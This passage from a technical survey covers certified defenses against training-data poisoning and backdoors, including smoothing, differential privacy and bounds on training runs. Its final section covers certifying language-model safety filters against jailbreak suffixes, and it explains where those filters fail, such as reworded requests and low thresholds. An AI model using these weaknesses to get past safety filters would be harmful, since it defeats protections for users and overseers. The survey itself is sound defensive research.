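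To calculate p cheaply, the method trains only a linear classifier on features from a fixed network. It fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares and predicts class 1 if the result is at least 1/2. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains the shortcut. If X holds the training features, y the labels and x the features of the test image, the prediction depends on:

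α · y, where α = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Each entry of α is the weight of one training label in this prediction. Flipping labels doesn't change α, so retraining on new labels takes only one multiplication and one addition per example.

Sampling isn't necessary either. Because the flips are independent, α · y is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the sum falls below a threshold. Calculating this bound requires minimizing a function of one variable. The certificate is deterministic, unlike most certificates from randomized smoothing.

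For example, suppose there are 100 training examples, all labelled 1 and each with a weight of 0.01, so the classifier predicts the majority label. With q = 0.3, about 70 labels remain 1 after the random flips, and the Chernoff bound gives p ≥ 0.9998. The formula certifies the prediction against ten changed labels, although an attacker would have to change about 50. The certificate is smaller because it has to hold for every learning algorithm with the same vote share, including ones far more sensitive to a few labels.

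On MNIST-1-7, the method was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. With 4% of the labels changed, its certified accuracy was 75%, while the undefended network did worse than random guessing. Levine and Feizi's label-voting method later tolerated far more changed labels on the same digits.

The paper also suggests that the method protects against altered images, on the grounds that making an image's features disagree with its label is equivalent to changing the label. This equivalence is doubtful because the proof assumes that only the labels change, whereas altering an image changes X, which can change every entry of α.

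### Gaussian noise on every training image

RAB, which Maurice Weber and colleagues published in 2023, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image. Its certificate applies the randomized smoothing formula to the whole training set, treated as one long list of pixel values. If the attacker moves each of m images by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the training set moves by at most ε√m. The prediction is safe if ε√m is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the share of models that vote for the winner.

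This works only for small attacks. If an attacker moves 130 images, 1% of MNIST-1-7, by a distance of 1 each, the training set moves by √130 ≈ 11.4. Even if 90% of the models voted for the same label, the defender would need σ = 8.9. The noise's standard deviation would then be almost nine times the range from black to white, and the models would learn nothing.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) defend against attacks that slightly alter some training images but leave their labels correct, so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. The defender adds noise to the whole training set, removes it with a diffusion model, trains a classifier and records its prediction for the test image. Repeating this many times gives pA and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA), as in RAB.

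The certificate guarantees that the prediction for an unaltered test image stays the same as long as the total change to the training set is within that radius. It doesn't cover changed labels or backdoor triggers in the test image. It also assumes that the attacker can't influence the diffusion model.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models in 1.7 GPU-days, at 15 seconds per model. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise. The certified radii are very small compared with the changes real attacks make. Sampling 10,000 votes caps the radius at about 3.2 at the highest noise level tested. The attacks in the same paper could alter 500 images by an ℓ2 distance of at least 3.5 each, which can move the training set as a whole by an ℓ2 distance of 78.

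In practice, the defense stopped many attacks that it could not certify against. When the defender fine-tuned a pretrained model, noise of σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy hardly fell. When the defender trained from scratch, σ = 0.25 cut the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack from at least 65% to at most 10%, but accuracy fell from 92% to about 72%. These results came from ordinary training on denoised data, without thousands of votes. Hong and colleagues conclude that either current attacks are much weaker than the worst case or the certificate is too pessimistic.

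### Combining subsampling with noise

Subsampling reduces how much noise a defender needs, because most poisoned images never reach a given model. BagFlip, introduced by Yuhao Zhang and colleagues in 2022, draws a random bag of training examples and replaces some pixel values and labels with random ones. Its certificate assumes a limit on how many pixels the attacker changes in each image, but not on how much each pixel changes. A faint change to every pixel therefore counts as the largest possible change to an image, and against such attacks BagFlip certifies no more than plain bagging.

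BagFlip also uses the same noise for pixels and labels. As Rose and Oprea point out, it therefore can't certify changed labels when the pixels are only black or white and there are more than two classes. Their own framework separates the two types of noise, covers all four of the limits in their threat model and applies to several ways of measuring image changes. To produce one vote, the defender:

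1. draws a bag of k examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement;
2. adds noise to each example's features and, if needed, its label;
3. trains a model on the noisy bag;
4. adds noise to the test image and records the model's answer.

The noisy data follow a mixture distribution, with one component for every possible bag. For MNIST and k = 50, there are about 10^239 components. Cohen and colleagues' proof for Gaussian smoothing requires the ratio between the densities with and without the attack, and this ratio is impractical to calculate for most mixtures of this size. Rose and Oprea instead bound how much the attack can change the mixture.

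They measure this with f-divergences. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, an f-divergence is the average of f(p/q) under Q, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. It is zero when the distributions are identical. KL divergence is one example. Another is total variation, which uses f(u) = ½|u − 1| and equals the share of probability that the two distributions don't have in common.

The divergence between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their matching components. With Gaussian noise, the bound for each component depends only on s, the number of poisoned examples in the bag. The 10^239 components therefore fall into 51 groups, for s from 0 to 50. For m poisoned examples, each moved by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε_f, the bound is:

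τ = Σ (from s = 0 to k) Binom(s; k, m/n) · δ(ε_f√s / σ)

Binom(s; k, m/n) is the probability that a bag of k examples contains exactly s poisoned ones. The function δ(r) is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are r standard deviations apart. For total variation, δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1. If the attacker can also move the test image by ε_te, the last part of the formula becomes δ(√(ε_f²s + ε_te²) / σ).

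Total variation gives a simple certificate. The attack can lower the winner's vote share by at most τ and raise the runner-up's by at most τ, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2τ. Suppose k = 50, σ = 0.5 and 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, with no trigger in the test image:

| Largest change to each poisoned image | τ | Lead needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance of 1 | 0.156 | 31.1 percentage points |
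| ℓ2 distance of 2 | 0.213 | 42.5 percentage points |
| Unlimited | 0.222 | 44.3 percentage points |

The last row is the plain bagging certificate. At a distance of 2, the noise hardly improves on it.

Total variation is too crude for backdoors, because the trigger affects every vote. With σ = 0.5, a trigger of size 1 and no poison at all, total variation would allow a class with 1% of the votes to rise to 69%. Rose and Oprea get tighter bounds from hockey-stick divergences. For each number β, the bound H is the most by which the probability of any event under attack can exceed β times its original probability:

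probability under attack ≤ β · original probability + H

With the best β, the same class can rise only to 37%. Exact hockey-stick bounds for all values of β are enough to give the largest certificate possible from the vote shares alone.

### Results for backdoors and small changes

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In the MNIST backdoor experiments, the attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by an ℓ2 distance of 1, but couldn't change labels. On MNIST-1-7, their method had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. RAB's certified accuracy was zero when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned, because its models train on all the poisoned images.

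The improvement over RAB is large, but 45% is low for a problem with two classes, because a classifier that always outputs "1" withstands every attack and is correct on about half the test images.

The benefit of limiting each change also shrinks quickly as the limit is loosened. Against attacks without a trigger, adding noise certified robustness to substantially more poisoned MNIST images than plain bagging at ε_f = 1, but to almost the same number at ε_f = 2. A distance of 2 can turn only four pixels from black to white, so the noise helps only against faint changes. Plain bagging was also more accurate when there was no attack.

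Label noise improved on bagging only for problems with two classes. On MNIST-1-7, strong noise on both images and labels produced certificates that hold when up to 3.5% of the training data is poisoned. An image remains recognizable when many of its pixels change slightly, but an example has only one label, so changing it removes the information the model needs. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise.

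### Differential privacy as a certificate

PixelDP applied differential privacy to the pixels of a test image. When the records are training examples instead, the same kind of limit applies to poisoned ones. A random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

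Here ε measures the privacy loss, not the size of a change to an image. The inequality is the hockey-stick bound with β = e^ε and H = δ. When δ = 0, the procedure has pure ε-privacy, which gives a simple poisoning certificate:

1. Let pA be the probability that a newly trained model gives the test image the most likely label, A, and let pB be the highest probability of any other label.
2. One changed example can divide or multiply either probability by at most e^ε. Applying this limit r times shows that r changes can divide or multiply it by at most e^(rε).
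3. After r changes, A therefore has a probability of at least e^(−rε) · pA, and any other label has a probability of at most e^(rε) · pB.
4. A remains the most likely label if the first value is larger, which means that pA > e^(2rε) · pB.

Suppose pA = 0.8, pB = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The condition gives r < log(8)/0.4 = 5.2, so the prediction stays the same after up to five changes. After five changes, A still has a probability of at least 0.294, and every other label has a probability of at most 0.272.

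This condition doesn't use all the available information. The answers other than A have a total probability of 0.2, which six changes can multiply by at most e^1.2, to 0.664. A keeps at least 0.336 and the runner-up can reach at most 0.332, so six changes cannot alter the prediction.

In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu used differential privacy to bound a poisoned model's expected accuracy. Liu, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023) that this bound doesn't guarantee any particular prediction. Hong and colleagues add that on CIFAR-10 the bound holds only if the attacker changes a single training example.

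### Certificates from private training

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, every example enters the batch with probability γ. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times that length. A poisoned example can therefore affect only the steps that use it, and its effect on each step is limited. The certificate shrinks as training continues because the example can affect more steps.

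Liu and colleagues used this mechanism to certify individual predictions. They measured privacy with Rényi divergences, which are easy to add up over many training steps. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small clothing pictures in ten classes, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% against 80 insertions or deletions, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. For this experiment they trained 1,000 models on the full dataset, and for CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models on subsets of 10,000 images.

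However, in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) found an error in Liu and colleagues' analysis, which accounts for the higher probability that a batch contains a poisoned example but not for the larger effect of having several in the same batch. With 80 poisoned examples among 60,000 and batches of about 128, roughly one batch in 77 contains at least two. The 52.21% figure must therefore be recalculated before it can count as a certificate, although the error may be small when few batches contain more than one poisoned example.

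Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version and a more precise method. The method calculates a privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for every ε, rather than a single pair of ε and δ. The profile contains the same information as the hockey-stick bounds for all β. Existing privacy software can numerically combine the profiles of many training steps, even when the steps use different types of randomness.

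They also separate insertions from deletions, because the two affect the noisy gradients differently. For an attack of size R, the program checks R + 1 cases, from all deletions to all insertions, and uses the worst one. They prove that the vote shares alone cannot give a larger certificate for DP-SGD. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more than the earlier privacy calculations did.

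The certificate has nearly the same form as the one for noisy images. At the noise levels they tested, Saxena and colleagues found that one step of DP-SGD behaves almost like adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ. Over T steps, this gives an approximate radius of:

R ≈ (σ / (γ√T)) · Φ⁻¹(pA)

Their CIFAR-10 settings were σ = 3 and γ = 128/50,000. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so a prediction with 90% of the votes tolerates about 27 insertions or deletions. Doubling the number of passes would reduce this to about 19. The models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which the certificate doesn't cover.

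DP-SGD also requires many trained models to estimate pA, because each private model gives only one vote. Deep Partition Aggregation needs only one model for each part of the data, and Saxena and colleagues extended it to backdoors by adding noise to the test image. Suppose there are 100 models, the noise has σ = 0.5 and 90% of all votes are for "ship". Without a trigger, up to 39 insertions or deletions in the training set cannot change the prediction. If the attacker can also move the test image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, that number falls to 30.

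## Bounds on the training run itself

Certificates based on voting or noise require many trained models and use only those models' votes. Other methods certify a single model by following its training run. They calculate a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause, then check whether every combination of weights within these ranges gives the same prediction.

Abstract Gradient Training, developed by Sosnin and colleagues, bounds the training run with interval arithmetic. It uses the same rules that bound the effect of changed pixels, except that the weights are uncertain too.

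### One training step

At each training step, the program calculates a gradient for every example in a batch, averages them, multiplies the average by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the model's weights. Suppose a model has one weight, currently 1, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The batch contains four examples, each with a gradient of 0.4, and the attacker can replace one example with anything.

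A replacement could have an enormous gradient, so Abstract Gradient Training clips every gradient to a range from −κ to κ, here −1 to 1. The certificate applies only if the actual training includes this clipping. The bounds for one step are then:

- The three remaining examples have a total gradient of 1.2.
- The replacement adds between −1 and 1, so the mean gradient is between 0.2/4 = 0.05 and 2.2/4 = 0.55.
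- The weight falls by between 0.005 and 0.055, to somewhere from 0.945 to 0.995.

For a batch of b examples with n replaceable ones, the highest possible mean gradient is:

(sum of the b − n largest gradients + nκ) / b

The lowest value is the sum of the b − n smallest gradients minus nκ, again divided by b. In a network with many weights, the program applies these formulas to each weight separately. The replacements that raise one weight the most may not be the ones that raise another the most, so the ranges include combinations of weights that no single attack can produce.

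After the last training step, the program runs the test image through the network using the weight ranges instead of exact weights. It certifies the prediction if the bottom of the predicted class's score range is above the top of every other class's range.

### Why the ranges keep widening

In the second step, the clean gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on a weight that the attacker may have changed. Suppose each clean example has a loss of ½(w − 0.6)², so its gradient is w − 0.6. The gradient was 0.4 at the start and is now between 0.345 and 0.395. The mean gradient is between 0.009 and 0.546, and interval subtraction gives a new weight between 0.890 and 0.994.

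An attacker can reach weights from 0.894 to 0.990. Interval arithmetic gives too wide a range because it subtracts the highest gradient from the lowest weight, even though the clean gradients are highest when the weight is highest.

This error compounds, and after ten steps the interval range is 0.43 to 1.14, while the reachable weights range only from 0.60 to 0.96. If the model labels a test image "ship" whenever the weight is above 0.5, the prediction is safe, but the intervals can't certify it. However long training lasts, the reachable range is never wider than 0.67, because the clean examples pull the weight back towards 0.6. The interval range exceeds that width at the tenth step and keeps growing.

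Neural networks add more sources of error because the backward pass computes gradients by multiplying uncertain weights, activations and loss gradients together. Sosnin and colleagues also tried CROWN's linear bounds, which helped in some forward passes. They kept intervals for the backward pass because linear bounds on softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, can be far looser than assuming that each probability is between 0 and 1.

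The method also allows for n poisoned examples in every batch, even though its certificate covers only n in the whole training set. It has to, because all n could fall in one batch and the program doesn't track how many the attacker has already used.

In return, the method requires training only one model, and the calculation usually added less than twice the time of ordinary training.

### Large batches and short training

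In the four-example batch, the replacement can move the mean gradient by up to 0.25 in either direction from its midpoint. In a batch of 400, it could move the mean by only 0.0025. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data, and their main experiments used both:

| Task | Examples in the dataset | Part of the model trained under attack | Batch size | Passes |
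|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Final layers of a small convolutional network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | Fully connected layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 |

On the electricity data, the certificate bounds the model's mean squared error. The bound was still informative when n was 10,000, the size of a full batch, so it covers small changes to every record. Making the network wider or deeper weakened the bound. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the bound deteriorate faster.

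The MNIST model trained for only three gradient steps, since each batch contained the whole dataset. The attacker could change labels but not images. Abstract Gradient Training certified more images than random label flips when the number of changed labels was small, but Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models did better at every attack size tested. Deep Partition Aggregation took about 20 hours to train, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

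For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to separate normal from abnormal eyes without showing it drusen, one of the three abnormal conditions in the dataset. They then fine-tuned it on batches of 3,000 drusen scans and 3,000 others, assuming that an attacker might have poisoned the drusen scans. If the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel, certified accuracy fell below the original network's accuracy, so skipping the fine-tuning would have given a better guarantee. If the attacker could change only labels, certified accuracy fell to that level at 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans.

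Backdoors were harder to rule out. On a binary classification task, a trigger of 0.009 per pixel reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even without any poisoned training data.

The driving experiment fine-tuned a network on video with difficult lighting, where the labels could again contain errors. The certified limit on its steering error rose with the number of poisoned frames and was very sensitive to how much each label could change. Neither fine-tuning guarantee covers the pretraining data.

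### Exact bounds for each step

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the error within each step. The method writes the forward pass, loss, backward pass and weight update as one optimization problem, then finds the lowest and highest value of each weight. The solver needs integer variables for the ReLUs, as in test-time verification. It must also handle products of two unknowns, because both the weights and the numbers they multiply can vary.

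In the one-weight example, this calculation gives the true range at every step. With more weights, it still loses information between steps, because it records only a separate range for each weight and not which values can occur together.

The main test used Two Moons, a set of points in two interlocking half-circles. There were 100 training points, and the attacker could move every coordinate of every point by up to ε. The network had 102 parameters, so each training step required 204 optimization problems. The certified accuracies were:

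| ε | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

FullCert is an earlier interval method from the same researchers. Exact steps make no difference when the changes are tiny but help considerably at ε = 0.01. Even at the smallest ε, they took 19 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for the other two methods.

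Lorenz and colleagues also report much less variation between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at the largest ε compared with 11.2 for FullCert, but these numbers are probably in different units. Accuracy on 200 test points changes in steps of half a percentage point, so an average of 81.4% can't have a standard deviation as small as 0.06 points. If 0.06 is a fraction, the standard deviation is six points, and the advantage over FullCert is much smaller than it appears.

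On a breast cancer dataset with 369 training examples, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases at ε = 0.01, while FullCert certified 38%. On a dataset of two types of iris flower at ε = 0.1, they certified 100% and 88%, a difference of only three flowers in a test set of 25.

The optimization approach can also describe unusual kinds of data error. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had not answered the question about mental health. They let each missing answer take any valid value and proved that 70 of the 71 test predictions would stay the same. When they instead allowed for people rating their mental health one level too high, they proved this for 65 predictions. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

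Size is the main obstacle. Increasing the network from 27 parameters to 152 raised the time for one pass from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds. With batches of 100, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of cases the solver examined in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552. Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps also keep the ranges from growing out of control, but they assume a convex loss, which networks with hidden layers don't have.

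### Linking the steps together

Sosnin and colleagues measured how much information is lost between steps. They trained a ten-parameter classifier for 14 steps on 128 points from a similar half-moons dataset and let the attacker flip one label. They then divided the run into blocks of steps, bounded each block as a single problem, and added up the widths of the final ranges for all ten parameters. Plain intervals gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. The optimization methods gave:

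| Steps in each problem | Linear relaxation: width | Linear relaxation: time | Exact problem: width | Exact problem: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 | 66 seconds | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 275.4 | 60 seconds | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 243.7 | 86 seconds | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 228.5 | 105 seconds | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| 14 (the whole run) | 207.7 | 157 seconds | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each training step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, removed less than half the width of the interval method's bounds, while solving the whole run as one problem removed 95%. At least in this small example, most of the looseness therefore came from treating the steps separately.

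The whole run took less time than blocks of three steps, probably because it starts from known weights, so the only unknown is which of the 128 labels changed. Each later block starts from a box of possible weights, which the solver must also search. The seven-step bounds were looser than the five-step ones, probably because more of the problems reached their one-hour limit.

Sosnin and colleagues checked the result by retraining the classifier for every possible label flip. Both ends of every exact range matched weights produced by actual flips. The certificates for predictions were still slightly pessimistic, because separate ranges allow all ten parameters to take extreme values at once.

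### The exact certificate

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes this last source of error by including the test predictions in the same problem. The solver chooses the poisoned data, computes every gradient step and counts the resulting test errors. Any solution it finds is a working attack. It also proves upper bounds on the number of errors, which serve as certificates. If an attack causes as many errors as the upper bound allows, no worse attack is possible.

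The experiments were small. All the models had a single linear layer:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 20 | Replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | Flip labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For six or more, it still produced a valid certificate, but a gap remained between the certificate and the best attack.

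Five flips among 100 labels allow about 75 million combinations, and most researchers would not want to retrain the model on each one. Four flips allow only 3.9 million, and retraining on all of them is feasible for such a small model. The program includes a search that retrains the model on many candidate attacks in parallel on a GPU, and for up to about four flips this search can prove the answer by trying every combination.

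Two other improvements gave the solver tighter limits on intermediate values. One calculated limits that apply to all the test points together instead of solving a separate problem for each. The other handled the clean examples separately from the replacements, so that the wide limits needed for arbitrary new data didn't affect the clean data. On Iris, these changes produced better certificates sooner but hardly helped the solver find stronger attacks, which came from the retraining search.

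On the Diabetes task, which is to predict how far the disease has progressed, the optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. Researchers could use such optimal attacks to design stronger attacks on larger models.

The older bounding methods certified 0% of test examples in all these experiments. The datasets are very small, so each poisoned example has far more influence than it would in a dataset of 60,000.

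"Exact" applies to one training run, with fixed starting weights and data order. A poisoned example must occupy the same place in its batch as the example it replaces. Abstract Gradient Training makes the same assumptions. A new random seed requires a new certificate, and the threat model excludes an attacker who could insert an example and shift all the later ones into different batches.

### Replacing the network with its infinite-width limit

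Another way to avoid following thousands of gradient steps is to find a formula for their result. No such formula exists for ordinary networks, but one exists for networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to training a simpler model that compares the test input with each training example, using the neural tangent kernel to measure similarity. For two inputs, this kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over random starting weights.

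With the right loss, the simpler model is a support vector machine, the same type of classifier that Steinhardt and colleagues protected with outlier filters. Its training problem is convex, so a short list of equations and inequalities describes the final model. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used these conditions to write an attack on the training features, with or without a trigger, as a mixed-integer linear program. It applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, but the resulting certificates were incomplete.

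*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) then obtained exact certificates against changed labels. Its method can certify one prediction at a time or calculate how many predictions in the test set a single attack can change. But it requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard, and in practice it handles only a few hundred labelled examples.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. A support vector machine gives each training example an influence between 0 and C, where a smaller C means stronger regularization. If C is small enough, every example gets the maximum influence, whatever its label. The model then predicts the sign of:

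Σ yᵢ Q(t, i)

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, either +1 or −1, and Q(t, i) is its similarity to the test input t. Changing labels changes only the yᵢ in this sum, so the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer.

Suppose five training examples are labelled +1 and have similarities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 1.1. Flipping the label of one of the 0.3 examples reduces the sum to 0.5, and flipping the other as well reduces it to −0.1. No single flip can change the prediction, but some pairs of flips can. Sorting the contributions is enough to prove this.

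### What the infinite-width certificates cost

On CIFAR-10, this method certified some predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's label-voting method, with its 1,000 models, can't certify any prediction against more than 500.

The results for typical images are less impressive. With kernel regression, a related model, the median certificate was 219 changed labels when the data was split into ten parts and 173 when it was split into 1,000. This supports the paper's argument against dividing the data too finely, but Levine and Feizi's system had a median of 392 with 1,000 parts and different base models. The gap between coarse and fine splits was larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

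The most obvious limitation is that real networks have finite width. The outputs of a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons differ from those of the kernel model by an amount proportional to ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This factor is 0.22 for 1,000 neurons and 0.014 for a million. The theory doesn't supply a usable constant of proportionality, so nobody can check whether the lead on a particular image is larger than the error. The certificate, which is exact for the kernel model, therefore isn't a proof about an ordinary network.

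The kernel also stays fixed during training, so an infinitely wide network doesn't learn new features from its data. The experiments relied on features from networks already trained on the images without labels. For CIFAR-10, the infinitely wide network on top of these features had one hidden layer and no activation function, so it could compute only linear functions of them. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore closer to a certificate for a linear classifier than to one for a deep network.

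Strong regularization can also lower accuracy on clean data, although the paper reports that accuracy remained competitive. Kernel regression does not need a small C, but it requires the similarity between every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion numbers for CIFAR-10. The researchers ran it without splitting the data only on MNIST-1-7, where a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best vote had fallen to zero.

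For networks of ordinary width, the paper instead uses Abstract Gradient Training to estimate how many changed labels each voting model can tolerate. This raised the certificates for small and medium numbers of parts, so interval bounds can be useful within a voting defense even when they are too loose to certify a large model by themselves.

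## Certificates for language models against altered prompts and poisoned data

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a test-time attack, the opponent alters the prompt, often to make the model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers call this a jailbreak. In a training-time attack, the opponent alters some of the documents or example answers that the model learns from.

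### Measuring changes to text

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit suits pixels because their values can change slightly, such as from 100 to 101. Tokens have no such small steps, since replacing "door" with any other token changes the word. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel* (2025) that a certificate for small changes to those numbers usually doesn't cover even one edit to the text.

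Image distances also require both inputs to have the same length. For texts of equal length, the Hamming distance counts the positions where the tokens differ, much as ℓ0 counts changed pixels. Edit distance can compare texts of different lengths too. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Adding "now" to the front of "open the door" shifts every original word by one position, but the edit distance is only 1.

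A jailbreak doesn't have to be small or hidden, because nobody needs to mistake the altered prompt for the original. Many attacks add a nonsense string that may be longer than the request. Some certificates therefore cover added tokens with any content, but only up to a set number and in set positions.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of threat model for a defense called erase-and-check. The defense places a safety filter in front of the language model to label prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter labels any of them harmful.

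The proof for an added suffix is short:

1. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags. The attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens.
2. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d, and runs the filter on each version.
3. One of these versions has lost exactly the attacker's tokens, so it is identical to P.
4. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt.

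The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, as long as the procedure tries every way of removing them. The number of versions then grows quickly. For a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, n = 36 and d = 20:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 531 |
| Separately, anywhere | All ways to remove up to d of n tokens | About 55 billion |

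The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, so measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 prompts. With DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for this task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts. Without the erasing step, 20-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter.

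A filter that flags everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the false-alarm rate matters just as much. Against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Each shortened version it checks adds another chance of a false alarm. "How do I steal a car in a video game?", for example, looks harmful without its last few words. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly flag 2% of safe prompts and 531 checks would flag 41%. DistilBERT avoided most of this increase, probably because its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

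The test prompts were also very short, averaging about 14 to 16 tokens. Even so, checking a safe prompt for up to six separately added tokens took 28 seconds. A 1,000-token prompt would require checking about 10^15 versions.

Kumar and colleagues tested faster variants that skip most versions of the prompt. One checked a random 30% of them and caught over 90% of the attacked prompts, but these variants have no proven guarantee. Even the full method offers no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the harmful request, because removing tokens from the reworded prompt never recovers the original request.

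### Smoothing by random deletion

Randomized smoothing can cover substitutions and deletions as well as additions. Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens at random and takes a vote over the model's predictions on the shortened texts.

Suppose the program deletes each token with probability p, and the classifier gives the correct label on a share μ of the shortened texts. After r edits, the correct label's share is at least:

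- p^r · μ for r insertions
- μ − 1 + p^r for r substitutions
- 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r for r deletions

The first bound holds because all the inserted tokens disappear with probability p^r, leaving a randomly shortened version of the original text. With p = 0.9, μ = 0.98 and two classes, the correct label keeps more than half the votes after any six insertions or substitutions, or after 30 deletions.

A fixed deletion rate doesn't take advantage of the extra information in long texts. At a rate of 0.9, a 100-token text keeps about ten tokens and a 1,000-token text keeps about 100. AdaptDel raises the rate with length, so the longer text might also keep only ten. If the classifier were still correct on 98% of the shortened versions, the certificate for that text would grow from six substitutions to 65. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an attacker who adds or removes tokens also changes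 the rate.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on reviews, emails and news with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most two points lower. They also report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase corresponds to roughly five extra edits, because allowing six substitutions instead of five multiplies the number of possible texts by about 1.6 million.

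### Certificates for larger safety filters

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to filters built from much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed each model to judge whether a prompt was harmful and ran it on many randomly altered copies. In one version, the program replaces each token with a blank with probability β. If the filter's average score is s on copies of the original prompt, its score after d substitutions is at least:

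s − (1 − β^d)

If an attacker substitutes d tokens, the blanks hide all of them in only a share β^d of the copies, and the certificate assumes that every other copy looks harmless. With β = 0.1, even a score of 1 guarantees only 0.1 after one substitution, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A filter that required half the copies to look harmful could therefore not certify even one substitution. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the filter flags a prompt if 46 copies in a million look harmful. At a threshold of 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero.

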